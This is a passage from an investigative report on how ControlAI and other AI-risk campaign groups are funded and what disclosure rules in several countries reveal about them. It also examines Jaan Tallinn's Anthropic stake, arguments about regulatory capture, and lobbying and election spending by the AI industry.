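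The second source is the annual return that tax-exempt organisations file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), usually Form 990. The IRS makes the returns public, and organisations must show recent ones to anyone who asks. A full return lists income, spending, the pay of senior staff and large payments to contractors. Groups with less than $200,000 in receipts and less than $500,000 in assets can file a shorter version. The gifts listed in ControlAI's German entry total roughly $125,000 to $135,000, so its US organisation may have been able to file the shorter version for 2025.

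Returns can show how a group spends its money even when they don't name its donors. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* used them to investigate American Resolve, a 501(c)(4) that campaigned on technology policy. In 2022 American Resolve raised $505,000 from undisclosed sources and spent $266,405, none of it on payroll. Of that spending, $200,405 went to Targeted Victory, the political consultancy that had created the group. In 2023 about 86% of the group's spending went to Targeted Victory. The 2024 return no longer broke the spending down.

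ControlAI's US organisation can keep its donors' names from the public. Since 2020, a 501(c)(4) has not had to give them to the IRS either, though it must keep them in its own records in case the IRS asks. A 501(c)(4) also need not reveal how much it has raised or spent until it files its annual return, as Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* pointed out about another group. With the usual extension, a return for 2026 isn't due until November 2027, more than a year after Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed their ban.

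Donors' tax returns sometimes reveal a gift that the recipient kept private. This is less likely when the recipient is a British company, because American public charities report grants to foreign organisations by region and amount and normally leave out the recipient's name. Private foundations do name foreign recipients. Anyone looking for gifts to ControlAI would also need to search for its legal name, "Secure Future Research", because a donor may have used that instead.

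### Is ControlAI a foreign agent?

The Foreign Agents Registration Act covers people who do political work in the US at the request or under the direction or control of a "foreign principal". That term includes companies formed under foreign law and most individuals who live abroad, as well as foreign governments and political parties.

ControlAI's structure comes close to this description. Nearly all the gifts to the US organisation came from a British company. Connor Leahy runs the American division, but Miotti is chief executive of ControlAI as a whole and controls a large share of the British company's votes. The authorities also consider whether the foreign body requests or directs the work, so money alone would not make the US organisation an agent. The two could equally be partners that pursue the same policy by choice.

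ControlAI's lobbyists are probably exempt from registering under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. People who work for a private foreign organisation can register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead, as long as no foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary of their work. ControlAI wants the US government to ban superintelligence and negotiate a treaty, which other governments might welcome without ControlAI working for them. In February 2025, the Justice Department decided to reserve criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act for conduct that resembles traditional espionage.

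Calling ControlAI a foreign agent on this evidence would be misleading. Still, a member of Congress might want to know that the group asking for an American law received its first year's money from London.

### Canada and the European Union

Canada makes lobbyists publish the most about their meetings. Organisations must register if their paid staff lobby for more than a set number of hours. In January 2026 the Commissioner of Lobbying lowered this threshold from 32 hours to eight hours in four weeks. ControlAI's Canadian employee, who briefed around 100 lawmakers in nine months, would easily have exceeded the new threshold.

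Registered organisations also report each month on conversations they arranged in advance with ministers, MPs, senators and senior officials, giving the date, the subjects and the officials' names. Testimony at a public committee hearing doesn't count, so appearances by Miotti, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour would not add to ControlAI's total of reported conversations.

These reports can be used to check ControlAI's claim that it held the most meetings in February 2026, for which the only other source is ControlAI itself. A high count would partly reflect its practice of briefing lawmakers one by one, because an organisation that meets ten MPs separately files ten reports but can file just one if it meets them together. ControlAI could therefore top the list for a month without reaching more lawmakers than a group that prefers receptions.

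Canadian registrations disclose government funding but not private donations. A Canadian MP can therefore find out which colleagues ControlAI has met and when, but not who paid for the meetings.

The European Union's Transparency Register works more like Germany's. Lobbyists must join if they want certain kinds of access, such as a meeting with a European commissioner. Non-profits that join must publish their budget and name any contributor who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of that budget. ControlAI campaigned on the EU's AI Act in 2023, but it does not now list the EU institutions among the places where it briefs lawmakers. If ControlAI registered its British company on either the EU or the German register, the company would have to name its largest outside donors.

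The table shows what each set of rules makes public.

| Place | Main duty | What becomes visible | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Short company accounts; no lobbying registration for staff who brief MPs | Directors, people with control, basic assets and debts | Income, spending, donors and most meetings |
| Scotland | Reports of face-to-face lobbying, with an exemption for small groups | Who met whom, when and why | All finances |
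| Germany | Registration, with annual financial figures | Range of total gifts, large direct donors, spending on German lobbying | The people who funded those donors |
| US | Quarterly lobbying reports and an annual tax return | Lobbying costs and issues, total income, major foreign financing | Ordinary donors and the names of members met |
| Canada | Registration and monthly reports | Dates, subjects and officials met | Private donors and total budget |
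| EU | Registration in exchange for access | Budget and large contributors | Smaller donors |

### What ControlAI chooses to publish

ControlAI publishes a list of the lawmakers who support it, the full text of its British bill and much of its advice on briefings. It also names its team and explains its two legal forms, but it does not name its funders. Ji found no funders named elsewhere on the website, although the home page invites "substantial donations".

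Research groups in the same field are often more open. FAR.AI, an American charity, publishes its tax returns for 2022 to 2024 and its application for tax-exempt status in *We are committed to transparency*. Most of these documents would be available on request anyway, and the public copy of a charity's return can leave out donors' names. FAR.AI also limits income from commercial AI developers to 10% of its revenue and promises to disclose what share comes from consulting for them. The limit is more valuable than the documents because readers can use it to judge a possible conflict of interest.

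Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, goes further by listing individual donors, with dates and amounts, in *Our funding*. One entry is a $600,000 gift from Jaan Tallinn in January 2025, made through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Tax records for such a gift would normally name the charity that holds the account rather than Tallinn, so without Epoch AI's list the public could not easily trace the gift to him.

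Neither organisation is a lobby group. PauseAI is a closer comparison because it is also a campaign group. Its Dutch foundation has a public page with a policy plan for 2026 and a section on its finances, which PauseAI says is partly there to meet publication requirements. ControlAI could publish at least as much without weakening its campaign.

### Should donors stay private?

The best argument for privacy is that people who support unpopular causes may face threats or lose their jobs. In 1958 the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership lists, because exposed members had suffered reprisals like these. In 2021 the court struck down a Californian rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors.

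This could apply to AI policy. An engineer at an AI company might have good reason to keep quiet about supporting a ban on the technology their employer hopes to build. Disclosure can also encourage critics to attack a group's funders instead of its arguments, even though who pays ControlAI has no bearing on whether superintelligence could cause human extinction.

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* suggests that groups which hold educational events or commission polls arguably have no vital need to disclose their funding. It objects to groups that pass money from undisclosed donors to super PACs, which spend money to influence elections. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who gave $500,000 to a super PAC under his own name, told Transformer that keeping some donors private in this way "seems pretty standard".

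ControlAI holds educational events, but it also wrote a bill that could send people to prison for life, and it asks busy lawmakers to trust its account of a technical subject. Those lawmakers have reason to ask whether any of its funders would gain from the law. A funder's interest wouldn't prove the advice wrong, but knowing about it could help them decide where to seek a second opinion.

ControlAI would find it harder to defend secrecy about its funding because its own bill would force large suppliers of computing power to record who uses it and for what purpose. Transformer criticized Public First Action on similar grounds, since that 501(c)(4) lists accountability and transparency as its top priority for AI policy but won't name its donors.

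The argument from privacy is also weak in Tallinn's case. He signs public statements on AI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund already publishes many of the grants it recommends to him, so disclosing what he gives to ControlAI would expose him to little he doesn't already face. If ControlAI has other large donors who want to stay anonymous, it could still disclose what share of its income comes from its biggest donor and whether any large donor has a financial interest in an AI company.

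A threshold like Germany's is a sensible compromise because it makes a group name the donors it depends on while letting an engineer who gives €500 stay anonymous. But a group can comply by naming a sister organisation as its donor. The Bundestag could fix this by requiring lobby groups to name the large donors behind any affiliated organisation that funds them.

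## Are the campaigns independent of their funders?

The campaigns seem to choose their own policies, but a few donors decide which campaigns can afford to continue. The best known of these donors, Jaan Tallinn, has a financial interest in AI policy because he owns a large stake in Anthropic, one of the companies that the proposed laws would restrict. Donors with no money in AI can also influence a campaign, because it needs their funding.

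### Tallinn's investments

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board, according to Semafor. His stake ended when Google bought the company in 2014. Fortune (2020) called him an early backer of OpenAI, but Semafor later reported in more detail that he offered to pay for OpenAI's safety research and in the end put in no money.

Tallinn's investment in Anthropic matters far more. In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced a $124 million Series A, a start-up's first large funding round, which Tallinn led. Anthropic announced in 2022 that he had invested again, in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried. *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic. Teraz może zostać jednym z największych wygranych*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, credits him with the whole $124 million. This is very probably a mistake, because Forbes estimates that he paid about $60 million across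 both rounds, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The table combines figures from CzechCrunch and Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*.

| Date | Event | Estimated value of Tallinn's stake | Multiple of what he paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Last private funding round | $11.1 billion | 185 |
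| November 2026 | Public offering at $83 a share | $15.6 billion | 260 |
| 19 November 2026 | First trade, at $111.50 a share | $21 billion | 350 |

By 24 November the shares had traded below $83. All three values also rely on an estimate that Tallinn owns 1.15% of the company. He declined to comment on his stake before the offering, and had earlier told Äripäev only that several later funding rounds had diluted it considerably (*Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini*, 2025).

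Tallinn's Anthropic stake would still be most of his wealth even if the estimate were far off. According to ERR News' *Jaan Tallinn tops Äripäev rich list with €10.3bn net worth* (2026), the stake was worth nearly €9.8 billion before the offering, about 95% of his fortune. At the offer price, a fall of a third of one per cent in Anthropic's shares would cost him about $51 million, as much as he gave away in 2024.

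Tallinn can't yet sell his Anthropic shares. Ámbito reports that some shareholders with more than 0.5% of the company must wait up to a year, and he may be one of them. He had not announced any plan for the money by late November. Friends and colleagues say he believes in putting his returns into non-profits that work on AI safety, according to ERR News' summary of a Wall Street Journal profile. His record supports this, but his formal pledge ended in 2024. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but Tallinn appears to have made no comparable promise about his shares.

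### Why invest in something dangerous?

Tallinn has given several reasons for investing in companies whose work frightens him. According to CzechCrunch, he told Äripäev that one was simply to be present and talk to the people there. He chose not to take a seat on Anthropic's board and argued for Luke Muehlhauser instead, a former director of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. By 2023 he thought this approach had failed. Anthropic and the other companies he had funded would not sign the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause, and he told Semafor that there was "a dissonance between privately being concerned" and publicly avoiding any remedy.

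Another reason is that his money takes the place of money from people who care less about safety. Before investing in Anthropic, he asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to seek offers from venture capital firms, according to Ámbito. If those firms would have invested anyway, his investment did not speed up AI. They plausibly would have, since prominent AI researchers have rarely struggled to raise money. But that undermines the hope of gaining influence, because a company that can easily replace an investor has little need to listen to him.

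Because Tallinn is well known for worrying about AI risk, his money may also have helped Anthropic in a way that a venture firm's would not. He has conceded that investors who shared the founders' concerns may have helped the company recruit its first staff. He hesitated to invest because it might look like approval, and discussed this with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. He still doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

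His third reason is that the profits pay for safety work. He argues that he can give more when he is richer, and that the world needs his gifts most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do best. But a private company's shares are hard to sell, and Tallinn admits that his plan works poorly if dangerous AI arrives soon, because his money would still be in the shares. He has also called fair the criticism that dangerous companies would have plenty of willing investors if everyone with his worries reasoned as he does.

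People familiar with Tallinn's 2021 investment told CNBC that he did not expect it to be profitable, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*.

### Does regulation help Anthropic?

Critics who distrust the campaigns start from this stake. Their argument has three premises:

1. Tallinn gains when Anthropic does.
2. Regulation helps established AI companies, such as Anthropic, against smaller rivals.
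3. The campaigns he funds ask for regulation of this kind.

If all three are true, the campaigns benefit his investment, whatever he intends. Some critics go further and say this is why he funds them.

The first premise is true, and it would still be true if he planned to give away all his shares, because a donor who plans to spend billions on safety still has a reason to want more money.

The second has a long history in economics. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. This is called regulatory capture. Bruce Yandle added in 1983 that such rules often have two kinds of supporters, whom he called bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists wanted bars closed on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted them closed because they sold illegal alcohol. The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's comparison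 to AI in 2023. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Andreessen has his own interest in the matter, since his firm invests in AI start-ups and helps to fund Leading the Future.

There is good evidence that compliance costs can favour large firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15%, and the market for those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated, at least in the short run. Small suppliers lost more business than Google did. A similar burden in AI could badly hurt a start-up while having little effect on a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

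But legislators can write rules that spare small firms. California's SB 53 applies its main duties only to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million, so Anthropic has to comply but most start-ups don't.

SB 53 still fits the critics' argument better than the other cases do. Encode co-sponsored the bill, SFF's evaluators have recommended grants to Encode from Tallinn's money, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. Anthropic already published a safety policy of the kind the law requires, so it gave up little. A law like this might give Anthropic a small advantage over a large competitor that had been less careful, but a large advantage seems unlikely.

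A licensing system could benefit Anthropic more. If every developer needed the government's permission to train an advanced model, companies with lawyers, safety teams and contacts in Washington would probably get it first. But the system could also seriously harm Anthropic if the regulator refused it a licence or took a year to decide, so the net effect would depend on the regulator.

### Would a ban help Anthropic?

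The argument is weakest against ControlAI, because a ban on superintelligence would restrict Anthropic directly. Alex Sobel's draft bill would ban automated AI research, and the American bills would pause all advanced development. Investors who valued Anthropic at well over a trillion dollars must have been counting on profits from models it has not built yet. A ban would make many of those models illegal. It would also give weaker companies time to catch up with whichever company was ahead when development stopped.

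A ban in Britain alone could help Anthropic. It would fall most heavily on Google DeepMind, because Anthropic does most of its research in the United States. But ControlAI's bill would also oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban, and ControlAI advised on the American proposal too, so it seems unlikely that the bill is meant to handicap Anthropic's competitor.

ControlAI also attacks Anthropic publicly. It began campaigning against responsible scaling policies only weeks after Anthropic had published the best-known one, and Andrea Miotti has since criticised the company's political donations. The two organisations also want quite different laws. Amodei has written that Anthropic and many other safety advocates had so far focused on policies that keep options open, prepare for a fast response later or give the world better insight into AI. ControlAI considers this approach inadequate.

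Warnings about AI don't seem to have hurt Anthropic's share price much. NDTV Profit reports that the company's offering documents acknowledged that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks without proper safeguards. Investors still paid more than the price range first announced, and the shares closed 17% higher on their first day. So a critic could reasonably say that talk of extinction costs Tallinn nothing. But campaigning for a ban could cost him billions if the ban passed.

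### Appearance and motive

A conflict of interest exists when a private interest could influence a judgement that someone owes to others, whether or not it does. Tallinn can give away his own money without owing anyone an impartial judgement. But when he joined the United Nations' advisory body on AI in 2023, he owed one to the governments that would use its advice, and the stake he already held in Anthropic could have influenced his judgement. ControlAI is in a similar position when it briefs lawmakers, who expect it to tell them if a backer would gain or lose from its proposals.

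The appearance of a conflict is therefore a problem even if the accusation of profiteering is false. A lawmaker who learns about Tallinn's shares from a hostile article may stop trusting what ControlAI said about the risks. Miotti's staff could avoid that by raising the subject first, which would take about a minute. They could also explain why a ban would probably hurt Anthropic.

The argument is much weaker as evidence of motive. Tallinn became worried about AI after meeting Yudkowsky in March 2009, twelve years before he invested in Anthropic, and he was giving money to MIRI and other safety groups long before Anthropic existed. It is much simpler to suppose that his concerns led him to invest than that he invented them for the sake of a later investment.

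Tallinn's sincerity in 2009 doesn't rule out a bias today. People tend to find reasons why companies that made them rich are better than the alternatives. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic was "way more safety conscious" than any other laboratory he had seen. He may be right, but he is not well placed to judge. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly because he feared becoming biased in its favour. Such a bias would most likely appear in small choices, such as criticising OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic for the same conduct, or preferring a policy that Anthropic could live with. Nobody seems to have checked systematically whether groups funded by Tallinn do this.

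### How a donor can steer a campaign

Donors most often influence a field by funding groups that already agree with them. Nobody in such a group has to change their mind, and its staff can honestly say that no donor tells them what to do. But if donors prefer one view, the groups that hold it grow, and lawmakers hear from them more often. Tallinn delegates much of this choice to SFF's evaluators and speculators, and sometimes gives them wide discretion. The computer scientist Aaronson (2022) wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charities as he saw fit, though ideally for something related to humanity's survival. Tallinn could predict roughly what someone like Aaronson would support, but not each grant.

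Donors can influence a group more directly by attaching conditions, such as paying only for work on one bill or asking to approve the group's public statements. The known conditions on Tallinn's money are mostly financial, such as SFF's matching pledges. Any terms that ControlAI's original donors set are private.

Groups may also guess what donors want and adjust their plans without being asked. This is hard for outsiders to detect, and the groups themselves may not notice it. ControlAI's early campaigns may be an example, since Gabriel Alfour has admitted that they were short partly for the sake of funding. He did not say that a donor had asked for a campaign on deepfakes, and perhaps none did.

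A donor can also stop funding a group. Even the possibility gives the donor some power, especially if the group has staff to pay and few savings.

### The Center for AI Policy

A lobbying group can close quickly when its donors leave, as the Center for AI Policy did. It opened in Washington in 2023 as a 501(c)(4), met congressional staff and, in April 2024, published a model bill that would have created a federal agency to license the most advanced AI systems. In May 2025, when the group was about to run out of money, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for donations on AI safety forums, but the appeal failed to save the group.

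Green-Lowe blamed the funders' priorities, arguing in a series of posts that they spent far too much on research and too little on persuading politicians, so good policy ideas never became bills. He also thought that grantmakers had too little experience of politics to judge political work, and that they lacked the clear written criteria other foundations use. He was not neutral, since he was asking for money, but he had worked on this problem in Washington.

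The large funders have said little in public about their reasons. SFF's figures fit only part of his complaint. The Center for AI Policy was missing from its 2025 list, but SFF's total funding for American groups that press for AI laws more than doubled that year.

Donors also don't seem to have punished the center for being too radical. MIRI demands more than licensing, and the amount recommended for it rose steeply in the same round. The evaluators may have thought that other groups were better run or had better prospects in a Congress that had turned against regulation. Thomas Larsen, who founded the center, had by then moved to the AI Futures Project, for which the evaluators recommended far more money.

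This case counts against the critics' view of Tallinn's motives. Licensing is the policy most likely to protect large AI companies, so a donor who wanted to protect Anthropic would have had a good reason to keep the center open.

The lack of a public explanation matters to other campaigners because a group that saw the center close could conclude that funders dislike licensing, direct lobbying, criticism of funders or poor management, and change its plans. Three of those four guesses would be wrong, and SFF could prevent them by publishing a paragraph of reasons.

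### Vitalik Buterin's gift

The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, no longer has to raise money every year to survive. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave it Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency, in a gift that Politico later valued at about $665 million. The institute has described the gift as unconditional.

Buterin can't threaten to withdraw money that the institute already has, which gives it about as much independence as a campaign group can get. It was able to call for a six-month pause in 2023 and a ban on superintelligence in 2025 without worrying that a technology investor would stop giving. It might have done both anyway, since it was already working on these risks and its leaders had strong views about them.

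But because the institute doesn't depend on donors, it lacks one of the few outside checks on a non-profit. The public can't vote out its board, and it can now ignore critics for many years without running short of money. The people who choose the board have most of the power that donors would otherwise have. Tallinn co-founded the institute, so it was never entirely separate from him.

The gift also made the institute a funder of researchers, online creators and other groups. Recipients have to think about what the institute wants, much as it once had to think about its own donors.

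### Fellows in Congress

The sharpest public dispute over whether funders steer the groups they support involved Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was the main funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of technology specialists while they work in congressional offices, government agencies and think tanks. Some of them worked for legislators drafting AI policy.

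The critics cited by Politico thought the programme's fellows would draw attention away from present harms, such as algorithmic discrimination, and towards distant catastrophes. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's links with AI companies that might benefit from licensing. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

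Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon chose its fellows independently and did not tell them which policies to support. The fellows worked for their host offices, which decided whether to take them. This is a good answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy directed the fellows' work. It is a less convincing answer to concerns about selection, because a funder that pays for AI specialists to enter government makes AI a more prominent subject there even if it never speaks to them.

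Congress has few technical staff of its own, so it has relied on outside fellows for decades. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists there since 1973. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for a group of AI fellows through that association. A legislator who wanted free expertise on AI could therefore get it more easily from fellows paid by the industry or by philanthropists worried about AI than from staff paid out of Congress's own budget.

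Horizon has kept placing fellows since then, but Congress has not created a licensing system, so "took over" was plainly too strong. Yet the arrangement is less transparent than ControlAI's briefings. A lawmaker who meets ControlAI knows that the visitor represents a campaign, but someone who receives a memo from a committee's own office may not know who paid its author. Congress could fix most of this by naming each fellow's funder on staff lists, or all of it by hiring more specialists itself.

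### Should philanthropists pay for politics at all?

Even a donor with no investments and no demands has more political influence than an ordinary citizen. In *Just Giving* (2018), the political philosopher Rob Reich argues that large-scale philanthropy is a form of power and deserves scrutiny as well as gratitude. A billionaire's foundation doesn't answer to voters, as a politician does, or to customers, as a company does. In the US, the public also subsidises it through tax relief.

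Reich would keep foundations, and he thinks their best justification is discovery. Politicians want results before the next election and companies want profits, so both tend to neglect problems that may take decades to appear. A foundation is free to study such a problem and try solutions that may fail. If a solution works, the public can decide through its government whether to adopt it.

Early work on AI risk fits this description very well. When Tallinn began giving to MIRI, hardly any government or company would pay for research on the subject, and the chance that the money would be wasted was a reason for a private donor to take the risk. Lobbying fits less well, because in Reich's account the donor offers a discovery and the public judges it, while ControlAI's donors also pay to influence that judgement. Reich's complaint about tax relief mostly doesn't apply to ControlAI, because donors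 to its American organisation get no deduction.

Other philosophers are more critical of donors. Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that philanthropy can give donors unequal power over other people, even when those people benefit. On this view, if a ban on superintelligence passed only because a few rich people could pay for hundreds of briefings, that would be a reason for regret even if the ban were wise.

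Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defended donors in *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy* (2019). He argued that harsh criticism would lead rich people to spend their money on themselves instead, that donors often fund valuable things that governments neglect, and that their giving is tiny compared with public spending. The last point is a poor defence of lobbying, because a small budget can clearly get a lot of attention from legislators. ControlAI's few British staff have briefed many parliamentarians.

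Getting lawmakers' attention did not give ControlAI control over their decisions. Those who met the group could refuse to sign, and about half did. Lobbying by persuasion leaves the decision with legislators whom voters can remove, so it is easier to defend than paying for their election campaigns. How much easier depends on whether the legislators know who is behind the argument and also hear from people who disagree with it.

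### A small circle of funders

Legislators may hear less disagreement than the number of groups suggests. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) described how donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, helped create the field of AI safety. These donors paid for careers advice, fellowships, prizes and online forums as well as research. People who entered the field this way tended to learn the same ideas about which risks mattered most and what counted as good evidence.

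Shared assumptions are not necessarily false. Researchers might agree about extinction because they have all examined the arguments and found them convincing. The groups also disagree about a lot, including whether to ban superintelligence, and SFF has funded several sides of that dispute. But a mistake they all share would be hard for them to notice, because the people best able to find it would often need money from donors who had made the same mistake.

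Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp encountered something like this in 2021 when they wrote *Democratising Risk*, which criticised research on existential risk for relying on a narrow set of values. Kemp worked at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded. He and Cremer said that some scholars had urged them not to publish the paper, for fear that donors would withdraw support from them or their institutions. They published it anyway. The warnings they described came from colleagues, who may have guessed wrongly what the donors wanted.

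The funders are also financially exposed to AI companies. Tallinn has said that he, Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute have all followed roughly the same policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. If Anthropic's employees become large donors, as Leicht expects, the field will have many more funders, but much of their money will also come from Anthropic shares. A law that sharply reduced Anthropic's value would then cut the budgets of many of the groups that had campaigned for it. Campaigners who want such a law would be wise to raise some of their money from other sources before it passes.

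## How do their spending and openness compare with the AI industry's?

The AI industry meets British ministers far more often than groups such as ControlAI do, and it spends much more on lobbying in Washington. The funding gap was smaller in the 2026 US elections, because a network that supports AI regulation raised at least $80 million. But Anthropic provided a large part of that money, and the network does not name most of its other donors. The industry's main election group, Leading the Future, named almost everyone who gave to its super PACs.

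### Meetings with British ministers

From October 2024 to December 2025, British ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. lgonza and a co-author counted these using government departments' published lists of ministers' meetings and the register of consultant lobbyists. Their ties to ControlAI give them an interest in showing that it is outmatched.

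The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, held 314 of the meetings, or about five a week. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 for all organisations outside the industry. lgonza and the co-author put the department's ratio at 8.7 industry voices to one. Their figures don't quite add up, since that ratio implies about 244 industry meetings, which together with the 28 others leaves about 40 of the 314 unexplained. The imbalance would be large however they classified those.

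The comparison with ControlAI itself is less fair, as lgonza and the co-author acknowledge. ControlAI spent this period briefing backbenchers and peers rather than ministers, and nobody knows how many meetings the industry held with the same people, because MPs don't have to publish them. The count also compares more than 50 organisations with one. The industry organisations averaged about ten ministerial meetings each, so a typical company had about ten times as many as ControlAI, not 530 times. The science department's ratio is a better guide because it compares all the industry's voices with all the others in one place.

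Many of these meetings may have had little to do with regulation. A minister who meets with Microsoft or Google about AI could be discussing a new data centre or software for the health service.

The nearest independent figure comes from Bicer (2026), writing for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, who mentions reports that Labour ministers had held more than 200 meetings with Silicon Valley firms in less than two years. That is much lower than the 530, but it covers fewer companies over a longer period, so it can't confirm the higher figure, though it makes a large total easier to believe. Anyone could repeat the full count from the departments' lists, but deciding which meetings were about AI would be hard because the official descriptions are often only a few words long.

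Companies also have ways to reach ministers that don't appear in the count. Twelve AI organisations employed outside lobbying firms, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had three. Some companies have hired former politicians. Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when ControlAI ran its first campaign, now advises Anthropic and Microsoft, and the former chancellor George Osborne leads OpenAI's international expansion. The committee that reviewed such appointments warned that Sunak's role could seem to offer "unfair access and influence", and he is not allowed to lobby the government for Anthropic. He says he will donate his earnings from both roles. ControlAI has persuaded 15 former ministers to sign a letter, but a former prime minister's advice is much more useful to a lobbyist than a signature.

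### Registered lobbying in Washington

Meta reported to Congress that it spent about $24 million on lobbying in 2024, while OpenAI reported $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. OpenAI and Anthropic both spent more in 2025. Meta's total covers all its lobbying, including on privacy and competition, and companies don't have to disclose how much they spent lobbying on AI.

Even if ControlAI's American organisation had spent all the gifts it received in 2025 on lobbying, OpenAI's lobbying spending in 2024 would have been at least 13 times as high. ControlAI's British company may have paid for some American work directly, so the gap could be smaller.

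Other AI-risk groups have more money, but still far less than the largest technology companies. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators recommended $4.9 million for five American groups that press for AI laws. That was about a fifth of what Meta spent on lobbying in 2024, and it had to cover everything the groups did, including research, polling and rent.

### Leading the Future

The AI industry's largest election network copied its structure from Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies used to support friendly candidates in both parties and attack hostile ones. One of the network's committees, Leading the Future, collects most of the money and passes it to Think Big, which spends on Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends on Republican ones. A fourth committee, Building the Future, began advertising in support of data centres in October 2026.

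Four people gave almost 99% of the $75.98 million that the lead committee had received by mid-October, a total reported in Libnanews' *Élections américaines*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future*.

The network told NOTUS that it and its affiliates, including non-profits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but Leading the Future itself reported only $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) for that period. The non-profits may have received much of the rest, though outsiders can't check, and some of it may have been pledged but not yet paid. Andreessen and Horowitz gave a further $25 million in February 2026. Brockman later dropped plans to give a second $25 million after OpenAI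 employees objected to the network's campaign against Alex Bores, a New York candidate.

### Public First and Anthropic

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded a network to oppose Leading the Future. It consists of a 501(c)(4) called Public First Action and three super PACs. Public First PAC raises money for the other two, the Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democratic races and the Defending Our Values PAC for Republican ones.

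The networks disagree less than their attacks on each other suggest. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported that both accept some regulation, especially to protect children. Leading the Future wants a single federal standard for AI. Public First has fought attempts to override state laws, though Carson would accept a sufficiently comprehensive federal law that replaced them. Neither network campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

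By the end of June 2026, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The organisers credited a backlash against the industry's election spending. The AI company Anthropic had given $20 million in February and gave another $20 million in July. If these figures are right, the group had raised at least $100 million by late July, about 40% of it from Anthropic.

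Describing the two networks as the industry and its critics is therefore misleading. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) groups Anthropic with the industry, and finds that AI companies and their leaders gave over $180 million to super PACs and non-profits ahead of the midterms. ControlAI wants to make much of Anthropic's future work illegal, so it can hardly count Anthropic's political spending as support.

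Jaan Tallinn does not appear to have funded the elections. US law bars foreign citizens from contributing to them, including through super PACs, unless they are permanent residents. Tallinn is Estonian, so he probably cannot pay for campaign advertisements, though he can pay for lobbying in Washington.

### The 2026 midterms

The best comparison uses independent expenditures, which are money that outside groups spend to support or oppose particular candidates without coordinating with them. Groups must report this spending to the FEC soon after making it. The table shows the totals filed by early December 2026, each network's results, and the larger spending figures that the press reported after the election.

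| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Independent expenditures | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
| Total spending reported after the election | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | $15.0 million for |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

The first row adds up the networks' committees. Most figures come from a tracker based on FEC filings, including Transformer's *Think Big* and *Building the Future*. The $16.3 million total for American Mission comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and dates from late November.

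Which network spent more depends on the measure. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Public First ahead in total spending, but that figure comes from Public First itself. Leading the Future spent about 40% more on independent expenditures. The larger totals presumably include staff, polling and the non-profits' own advertisements. Adding up all the committees' payments would overstate Leading the Future's spending, because by mid-October its lead committee had paid $47 million to other committees, which then spent the money again.

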